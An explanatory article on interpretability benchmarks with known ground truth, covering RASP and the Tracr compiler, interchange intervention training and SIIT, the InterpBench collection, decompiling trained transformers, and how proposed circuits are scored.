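# Interpretability challenges with known ground truth: how they are built, what they measure and how they train researchers

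## What a ground-truth challenge is and what can be known in advance

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Developers design the training process that sets those numbers, but they don't choose the numbers themselves, so a researcher who proposes an explanation of the network has no design to check it against. A ground-truth challenge addresses this by using a network into which its designer has deliberately put a structure, such as a program, a decision rule or a hidden behaviour. The designer then tests whether a method, a person or an AI agent can recover that structure, and marks answers against the ground truth, which is what the designer knows to be true of the network.

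### The missing answer key

Without an answer key, researchers have to test explanations by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a successful case in *Would this change your answer?*. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. An AI agent investigating the mistake proposed that the function's parameter names, max and min, were the cause. With the parameters renamed a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. The explanation passed this test, but Karvonen and colleagues do not treat explanations of this kind as ground truth, because they expect many of them to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause. This explanation also covers only the model's behaviour, not what happened inside the network.

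Researchers usually test claims about a network's internals by causal consistency, which means changing something in the network and checking whether the explanation predicts the change in output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that there are several rival definitions of consistency and several ways of disabling part of a network, and that they give different results. Choosing among them requires checking which procedure accepts true explanations and rejects false ones, but nobody has true explanations of the networks people care about.

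In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how many explanations can fit one network. They took a network small enough to search completely, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's components and connections that carry out the task, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, and found 159 exact matches, with some for each algorithm. Most of these more than 45,000 explanations contradict one another. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so a network that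 does several tasks may be less ambiguous than a toy network that does one. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer fixing a particular fault, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to trust a tool on a network whose dangerous behaviour has not yet appeared. The problem also arises outside mechanistic work. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) concerns methods that explain a model's outputs, and notes that explanations can score similarly on fidelity and still be inconsistent or misleading. It therefore generates datasets whose design fixes how much each part of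 the input matters. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations on these datasets.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A typical layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, with normalisation steps left out, in a form equivalent to

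$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input's initial representation, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one component's term and see how the later computation changes. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, while the activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input.

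A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A feature present at strength 1 reads as 1 along its own direction and as −0.5 along each of the other two. This is easy to decode when only one feature is present, but if all three are present at strength 1, they cancel to zero. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to several things for other reasons.

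Circuits connect such parts into a computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the name Dursley enters the network as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An early head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, a second head uses that record to find "urs" and makes it a more likely prediction for the next token.

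### Ablation and the interchange intervention

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its mean over many inputs, or to its value on another input. As Rai and colleagues explain, the choice matters. The network may never have produced a zero there during training, so performance could drop because the value is unusual, not because information was lost. The mean can also be unusual. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real activation falls. A value from another input avoids this problem.

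*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists what researchers ask of a proposed circuit: whether it reproduces the network's behaviour, includes every component the network uses for the task, works alone with everything else ablated, and could be smaller. The answers are rarely clear-cut. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. On an ordinary network it is hard to tell whether the remainder reflects a fault in the method or a part of the mechanism that the method missed. With a planted circuit, researchers can check by comparing the proposed circuit with the known one.

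An interchange intervention is a specific way of swapping in values from another input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as a function of a model, two inputs called base and source, and a set of internal variables. The function returns the model's output on the base input when those variables are set to the values they would have had on the source input.

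*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at some location and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the location should hold 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the value at that location in the base run with the value from the source run should therefore change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network does output 12, the result is consistent with the hypothesis.

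The hypothesis has passed only a weak test, though, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if the location held y + z. A source of (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two possibilities, since the swap would then give 12 if the location held x + y and 15 if it held y + z. This is why Geiger and colleagues require agreement on every pair of inputs. For networks where that is impractical, researchers sample pairs and report how often the outputs agree.

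### Five things a designer may know

Designers do not all hold the same kind of key. The table runs from the most knowledge of the network's interior to the least.

| What the designer knows | How the designer arranges it | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The full program in the weights | Translate a written program directly into weights | Very little |
| Which components form the circuit | Train a network while tying chosen components to chosen steps | How each component carries out its step |
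| The feature directions in the data | Generate artificial activations from chosen directions | How a network would compute or use those features |
| The rule that labelled the training data | Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled examples | The mechanism the network learned |
| The behaviour trained in | Train a language model further until it shows the behaviour | The mechanism, and whatever else the training changed |

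Someone who has written the program a network runs, for instance with the compiler Tracr, can read off the circuit, where each variable sits and how the network behaves. Someone who knows only the behaviour or the circuit cannot work out everything else. For example, Gupta and colleagues train networks to follow chosen circuits and assign steps to whole attention heads and MLPs, so their answer key identifies the right head but not the direction inside it that carries the information.

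The gap is widest, and easiest to overlook, with labelling rules. The full rule for XOR is a table of four rows, but it did not single out one of the 85 circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The task is elementary, yet the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In a milder case, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on pairs of sentences labelled by a known logical algorithm. One reached 88% accuracy and partly reproduced the algorithm's intermediate steps, while the other reached 46% and showed no such structure. In puzzles like those the researcher Stephen Casper has posed, a labelling rule gives the solver a hypothesis to test, and the designer may also have only a hypothesis.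 Model organisms are language models deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour for study. Their makers likewise know what behaviour they trained in but may not know how the network produces it.

### Testing methods and training people

Ground-truth challenges have two main uses, and a design that suits one can be poor for the other. Testing a method requires many comparable cases and a score a computer can calculate. Gupta and colleagues built a collection of 86 small transformers, each with a list of the connections in its circuit, so a program can mark a method's answer connection by connection. The number of cases matters, since on 16 of these networks they found a clear difference between two circuit-finding methods that had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks.

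Someone learning on an ordinary network can easily finish with a persuasive story and never find out that it was false. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers in this field have commonly made a similar mistake, treating hypotheses as conclusions. An answer key exposes the mistake, provided the puzzle is hard enough to require an investigation and easy enough to finish. The feedback also has to show where the reasoning went wrong, so a score of 0.7, though useful for ranking methods, is nearly useless to a beginner. A benchmark needs dozens of similar networks, but a learner might have nothing more to learn after a few. A good student could spend a week on a single unusual network, even though it would be worthless for comparing methods.

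Building a challenge can also train researchers. Gupta and colleagues produced their benchmark in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

### What makes a challenge informative

The value of a result depends on whether the designer has verified the ground truth, whether the answer can be scored, whether solvers can reach it by a shortcut, and how closely the network resembles networks trained without anything planted in them.

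Verification comes first because a designer can try to plant a structure and fail. When Gupta and colleagues examined networks trained by an earlier technique for imposing a circuit, they found components outside the circuit that still affected the output. A method that correctly reported those components would have lost marks. The XOR result raises another problem, because a defensible answer will lose marks if the network contains a second circuit that works equally well and the key lists only the planted one.

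A paragraph is harder to score than a list of connections. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by scoring yes-or-no claims about whether a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. This makes the scoring objective, but the claims cover less than a full explanation would.

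Shortcuts are a danger because solvers may reach the correct answer without using interpretability. For example, some tools describe a network's activations in words. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Li and co-authors that solvers could pass the standard tests for these tools without any access to the network's internals.

The hardest property to achieve is resemblance to ordinary networks, and making a model more realistic tends to make its ground truth harder to verify. Compiled transformers have the most exact answer keys, but most of their weights and activations are zero. This matters because success on artificial tests may not carry over to natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that read activations, all of which had helped investigators find implanted behaviours in earlier work. None helped an AI agent predict how prompt edits would change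 naturally arising behaviours, across two target models and three families of predicting model. The earlier tests' lack of realism may not fully explain this, because the task also changed from uncovering a hidden behaviour to predicting the effect of an edit. They cite a cleaner comparison from Hase and Potts (2026) on training models to explain their own answers. One method gained 35 percentage points where researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

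A method can fail on a planted network because of how the circuit was planted, so failure, like success, may not be decisive. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. But the gradients in their networks, which measure how the output responds to small internal changes, were unusually small, possibly because of how they had trained the networks. They suggest that these small gradients are a reason some gradient-based methods did badly.

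## Compiling a written program into transformer weights

A designer who wants the most complete answer key can write a program first and then build a network that runs it. This requires a programming language containing only instructions that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

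### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with the input tokens and their positions, numbered from 0, and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

An element-wise operation applies the same calculation to each position separately. For example, testing whether each token equals x turns the sequence x, a, x, x into 1, 0, 1, 1. In a transformer, an MLP can perform this operation because it also processes each position separately and can approximate almost any function if it is wide enough.

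Moving information between positions takes a selector and an aggregation. A selector compares every pair of positions by a fixed rule, such as "is no later than", and records the results in a table of ones and zeros. It corresponds to the attention pattern of a head, which sets how much each position draws on each of the others. Aggregation then averages a sequence over the selected positions, as a head does when it combines what it has read. If $S_{ij}$ is 1 when position $i$ selects position $j$, and $v$ is the sequence to be averaged, the result at position $i$ is

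$$\text{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

with a default value, usually 0, where a position selects nothing.

RASP excludes operations that a transformer's structure doesn't allow. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a program cannot loop more times on a longer input. A selector must also evaluate each pair of positions independently of the others. A program therefore gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads needed for its task. For example, a program that reverses a sequence uses two layers, because it first finds the length and then computes which position to copy from.

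### From program to weights

The software that Weiss and colleagues wrote could lay out a program's heads and layers, but it produced no weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing part, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
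prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with the tokens and positions at one end, the output at the other, and a node for each operation. In this graph, is_x depends on the tokens, and frac_prevs depends on is_x and the positions.

The compiler next lists the values each node could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. Tracr needs this list because it stores many variables as one-hot vectors, which have one dimension for each possible value and a 1 in the dimension for the actual value. It stores other variables, such as fractions, as a number in a single dimension. The programmer chooses which encoding to use.

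Tracr then translates each node separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table if its input and output are one-hot. A selector and its aggregation become an attention head, in which one matrix scores pairs of positions and another determines what the head copies.

An attention head uses the softmax function to convert scores into weights that add up to 1, so it must attend to at least one position, whereas a RASP selector may select none. Tracr therefore requires every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence marker. A selected position scores 1, the marker scores ½ and everything else scores 0, and Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100. The selected positions then share practically all the weight equally, because the marker's weight is smaller than each of theirs by a factor of $e^{50}$. If no position is selected, the weight goes to the marker instead.

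The marker also lets a head count, although a head can only average. Suppose a head attends equally to the marker and to $w$ selected positions, and reads 1 from the marker and 0 from the rest. Its output is $1/(1+w)$, from which an MLP can recover $w$.

Tracr then assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after everything it depends on. It follows rules of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary. In frac_prevs, the MLP that computes is_x has to come before the head that averages it, but every layer begins with attention. The compiled network therefore has two layers, and the attention in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 do nothing.

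Finally, Tracr gives each variable its own labelled dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. It then sets the weight matrices to read from and write to these dimensions. For frac_prevs, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one for each token, one for each position and one that always equals 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

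### Running frac_prevs by hand

Take the input x, a, x, x. The MLP in layer 1 marks each x, giving 1, 0, 1, 1. The head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \tfrac12\\ \tfrac23\\ \tfrac34\end{pmatrix}$$

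Each row of the matrix shows where one position attends. The beginning-of-sequence marker does not appear because every position selects at least itself, so the marker gets almost no weight.

The answer key for this network covers every component:

| Component | Reads | Writes | Value on x, a, x, x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| MLP, layer 1 | Token dimensions | is_x | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
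| Attention, layer 2 | Position dimensions, to decide where to attend; is_x, to average | frac_prevs | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| MLP, layer 2 | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Researchers can use this key to check several kinds of answer. A circuit-finding method should recover the path from the tokens through the first MLP and the second layer's head to the output, as well as the position information that determines where the head attends. A feature-finding method should recover the directions for is_x and frac_prevs.

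A researcher can also use the key to predict the result of any intervention. Suppose they replace the value of is_x at the third position with 0, its value there on the input x, a, a, x. The marks become 1, 0, 0, 1, so the output should change to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The first two values stay the same because they don't depend on later positions. Ablating either of the empty components should not change the output.

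The key identifies the program in these weights, but other programs may perform the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that answer the same yes-or-no question about a list of numbers.

### Writing programs in quantity

Comparing interpretability methods takes dozens of compiled networks, but RASP programs are slow to write because even familiar algorithms need rethinking without ordinary loops. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to automate the work by asking a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each of 121 simple algorithms.

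Every program had to pass five checks. It had to run without errors, match a hand-written Python function on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's validator, which catches some programs that would not compile into equivalent weights, and compile without crashing. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. The last check is useful because the compiler approximates some numerical functions, so a correct program does not guarantee a correct network.

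Only 49 of the 121 programs were correct, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand. They then used 20 programs as examples in the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was more in RASP than in the algorithms. The programs it got right were mostly short, and its score was 0.29 out of 1 when each program was weighted by its number of RASP functions.

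These results are for models from early 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the failures to become rarer as models improved. Programs can also be generated without language models. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for constructing programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP based on counting, from positive and negative examples, and the first automatic method for verifying them.

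Gupta and colleagues have already used the collection to build another benchmark, in which 59 of the 86 networks follow circuits from TracrBench programs.

### How compiled networks can mislead

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of a compiled frac_prevs network with those of a transformer that had learned the same task by ordinary training. The distributions looked very different because most of the compiled weights were zero. These zeros can make a poor method look good. In the compiled network, a tool that only listed the components with non-zero weights would find the right MLP and head. The same tool would be useless in a trained network, where nearly every component has non-zero weights.

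Compiled networks also have no superposition. Each variable has its own dimension, so a tool that inspects dimensions one at a time will find every variable, even though it would fail on a network whose features overlap. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with individual dimensions. This would hide the variables from such a tool, but they would still be at right angles to one another, so they would be no harder to separate once found.

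Gupta and colleagues add that compiled networks use only a small part of their activations for the task. In frac_prevs, for example, the dimensions that distinguish a from b and c don't affect the answer. The programs are also unusual in that a RASP selector either selects a position or ignores it, and the program returns a definite output. Circuits in language models, by contrast, often work by making some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less.

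Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled networks are suitable for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled network counts against a method, though success is only weak evidence for it. In their view, someone who developed a method on compiled networks would end up tuning it to the zeros in the compiled weights.

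The argument is mostly right, but it assumes that compiled networks are easier to interpret in every respect. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on something that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Useful gradients are probably one example. When a compiled head selects a single position, its attention weights are so close to 0 and 1 that a small change in the scores barely changes them. A gradient-based method would get almost no signal from the head's choice of position, even if it worked well on trained networks.

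### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used a single matrix $W$ to translate between the original stream of $D$ dimensions and a smaller one of $d$. Every component reads from and writes to the smaller stream through $W$. They froze all the other weights and trained $W$ to minimise

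$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed networks, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are the outputs of their layers. The first term preserves the answer, and the second is meant to preserve the steps that lead to it.

For frac_prevs, 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14. Lindner and colleagues found that with 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly had dimensions to themselves, and the dimensions for a, b and c had disappeared. The position variables overlapped, as did is_x and the input dimension for x, which carry almost the same information. Compression had therefore produced superposition in a network whose features were known in advance.

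Compression did not always preserve the program. Another program sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many are no larger, and then moving the number to that place. After compression the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The original network stored each number's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed network appeared to store it as a single quantity. A method that correctly described the compressed network would therefore have lost marks if it were scored against the original program.

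Compression also leaves the network's structure unchanged. Gupta and colleagues note that a component whose weights are all zero stays that way, because $W$ only changes the component's input and what happens to its output. The idle attention and MLP blocks in frac_prevs therefore remain idle. In response, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the compiled circuits, which gives more natural weights.

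### Whether trained transformers contain such programs

Compiled networks would be a poor guide if trained transformers never worked the way compiled ones do. Weiss and colleagues checked this early on by training ordinary transformers on eight tasks, using the number of layers and heads in each task's RASP program. The best network for each task reached at least 96% accuracy. But the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token appears, and partly matched on reversing a sequence. On sorting, one-layer networks did about as well as networks with the two layers the program required. The one-layer networks had apparently learned to count each token and use the counts to work out the order, which works when the alphabet is small.

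Later researchers disagreed about how well transformers learn tasks that short programs can solve. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason for doubt. A large network with random initial weights probably mixes many computations together chaotically, so training may not easily find a short program even when one exists.

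Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested this directly by converting small, ordinarily trained transformers into programs. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP that allows uneven attention. This program has separate variables for the routes information can take through the heads, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network.

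They then delete every line that doesn't affect the network's predictions and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "equals". They count the result as a success if it reproduces all the network's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

Both most-frequent-character networks shrank to equivalent three-line programs. The program averages the one-hot vectors of the tokens so far to get each character's share of the string, which is the same as computing frac_prevs for every character at once. It then predicts the character with the largest share.

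Other programs were also easy to recognise. A network that copied strings without repeated tokens used the two-step method described earlier for continuing "Dursley". One that checked brackets nested up to four deep compared the shares of opening and closing brackets, measuring each relative to the beginning-of-sequence marker's share. Tracr's counting trick uses the marker in a similar way, but this network learned to do so through training.

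Whether a network could be decompiled depended heavily on whether it still worked on inputs longer than those in its training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. They obtained networks that passed the longer test on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and they could decompile networks for all eight. Decompilation failed on the other three tasks, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks for 14 of these languages passed the longer test, and nine of those 14 could be decompiled. Decompilation failed for the three languages whose networks did not pass.

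Huang and colleagues think the method failed on networks that did not generalise because those networks probably contain no short program. Some of their evidence supports this. Six networks were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them. When Huang and colleagues looked only for a program that matched the network at the training lengths, they found one for just three of the six. A network can evidently be very accurate at those lengths without containing a short program that this method can find.

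Decompilation failed for five formal languages even though their networks generalised, with 100% accuracy on the longest inputs, so these failures need a different explanation. The method replaces layer normalisation, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input, with a fixed linear operation, and these five networks stopped working after the replacement. One of them checked brackets nested up to three deep, but the method worked on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve. It seems unlikely that depth three alone has no short program, so this failure probably comes from the method or the particular network.

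The result of decompiling a network also depends on chance in training. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues retrained one network design with ten random seeds. They could decompile 56 of the 80 networks. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent character decompiled to the same program, but the researchers could decompile only one of the ten trained to count from one number to another.

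These recovered programs can't be checked against a known correct program. Earlier researchers trained decompilers on compiled networks, where they could compare the result with the original program. Huang and colleagues can show that a program matches the network's predictions and that the deleted parts were unnecessary, but as with the XOR circuits, a different program might do equally well. Several of the programs, including the one for copying, match algorithms that theorists had already proposed, which gives them some support.

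For small networks that generalise on algorithmic tasks, a compiled program is often a realistic guess at the algorithm, even though the compiled weights are unrealistic. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found the copying mechanism in real language models. They have not yet tested their method on a language model.

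## Training a transformer to follow a chosen circuit

A semi-synthetic transformer has a known circuit without the unnatural weights of a compiled network. Its designer chooses a circuit, assigns each step to particular attention heads or MLPs, and trains the network by gradient descent, with a penalty when those components don't carry out their assigned steps.

### Interchange intervention training

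*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT). IIT was originally meant to build people's knowledge of a task into a network so that the network would generalise better. It outperformed multi-task training and data augmentation on tasks involving images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences. Other researchers later used it to plant circuits.

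IIT needs a high-level model, which is a small program whose variables are the steps of the intended computation, and a map from each variable to a part of the network. Training then performs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network, and penalises the network if its output differs from the program's:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(H, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

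Here $H$ is the high-level model, $N$ is the network, $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs, $V$ is a variable, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to $V$. IntInv is the output on the base input after the swap. Each training step adjusts both the weights that processed the base input and those that produced the swapped-in value from the source input.

A tiny network that computes AND shows why ordinary training is not enough. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two inner units:

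$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

It outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, which is correct on all four inputs. The high-level model stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate variables, which the map assigns to $h_1$ and $h_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable sets both high-level variables to 1, so the high-level model outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ is 0.45 from the source and $h_2$ is 0.5 from the base. These add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

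The network's output differed from the high-level model's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, although it was correct on every ordinary input. One training step on this pair raised the weight of 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of 0.5 to about 0.55, and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold. The outputs then matched on all 32 swaps.

If the loss reaches zero, the assigned parts of the network respond to swaps exactly as the high-level model does. The loss puts no such condition on the other parts.

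### Components outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this gap with a network that computes $3x + 2$ and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose component A, the one in the circuit, outputs $3x$, while B outputs $x$ and C outputs $-x$. The network sums these outputs and adds 2.

B and C cancel, so the network's output is always correct. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping A gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the high-level model. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But swapping B gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5, the correct output for the base.

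Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, and call the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT):

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(N, b, s, V')\Big)$$

Here $V'$ is a component with no assigned variable, and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base input. Swapping such a component should not change the output, so this loss would penalize the network above for answering 8. A third loss rewards correct outputs when no component is swapped.

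Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until two accuracies reached 100% on held-out inputs. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on assigned components after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The second, its strict version, is the share of swaps on unassigned components that leave the network's output unchanged.

The strictness loss still allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant. If B always output 2, for example, swapping its output would have no effect, but the network might depend on that 2 to get the right answer.

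### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks, up from 17 in the first release, that Gupta and colleagues built with SIIT. For 85 of the 86, the high-level model is a transformer compiled with Tracr. The transformer trained to match it usually has more attention heads, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained transformer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in that layer. Training one network typically took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

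The remaining network performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and co-authors had earlier worked out a circuit for this task by hand in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version, in which one step finds where the repeated name first appeared, the next uses that position to identify the name, and the last makes every other name more likely. Each step occupies a whole layer, so this key is coarser than the others.

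The main evaluation used 16 of the networks built from compiled programs. In each one, Gupta and colleagues swapped every component in turn and recorded how often the output changed. In networks trained with SIIT, unlike those trained with IIT alone, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. The largest effect was in the network for frac_prevs, where swapping one such component changed 9% of outputs.

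In 11 of the 16 networks, swapping any component in the circuit changed almost every output. One network, which returns its input unchanged, had a circuit component with no measurable effect. A method that left this component out would get a lower score, even though leaving it out is reasonable.

The circuit identified by hand in GPT-2 small looks much less reliable on the same test. Swapping a component inside it changed 2.8% of outputs on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. Earlier comparisons of circuit-finding methods had used this circuit as ground truth.

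Zero ablation also casts some doubt on the planted circuits. Setting a single component outside the circuit to zero sometimes had a large effect, although replacing it with its mean had little. In a network that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. Much of the effect probably comes from removing constant contributions, since most of the outside components that mattered under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. A few did not fit this pattern.

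Replacing all the outside components with their means at once gave a more troubling result. Accuracy on classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. On frac_prevs, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that so many simultaneous changes push a network into unfamiliar states. But replacing a component that never varied would change nothing, so the result suggests that some outside components vary with the input and matter together, even though none matters much alone.

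SIIT made the weights more natural. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the distribution of weights was from that of an ordinarily trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. When they removed the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected, the accuracy of SIIT networks also correlated more strongly with that of ordinary networks (0.80) than the accuracy of compiled networks did (0.57). These are fairly weak tests of realism, because two networks can have the same distribution of weights but quite different mechanisms.

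### Scoring a proposed circuit

InterpBench grades circuits by their edges, the connections between components. Most circuit-finding methods give each edge an importance score, and the user decides how many of the top edges to keep. Gupta and colleagues use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve so that the grade doesn't depend on this choice. The curve plots the share of the true circuit's edges kept against the share of other edges kept, as the cut-off moves down the ranking.

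Suppose a network has six edges, two of them in the circuit, and a method ranks them as follows:

| Edges kept | Score of the last edge kept | Is that edge in the circuit? | Share of circuit edges kept | Share of other edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | No | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | No | 1 | 1 |

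The area is ½ × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 0.875. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, since it does so in seven of the eight pairs. Random scores would give an area of about 0.5.

When the true circuit is small, a method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still identify the circuit poorly. Suppose a network has 100 edges, five of them in the circuit, and a method ranks five wrong edges first and the five right ones next. Each right edge outranks 90 of the 95 wrong ones, so the area is 0.947, but the top five edges include none of the circuit.

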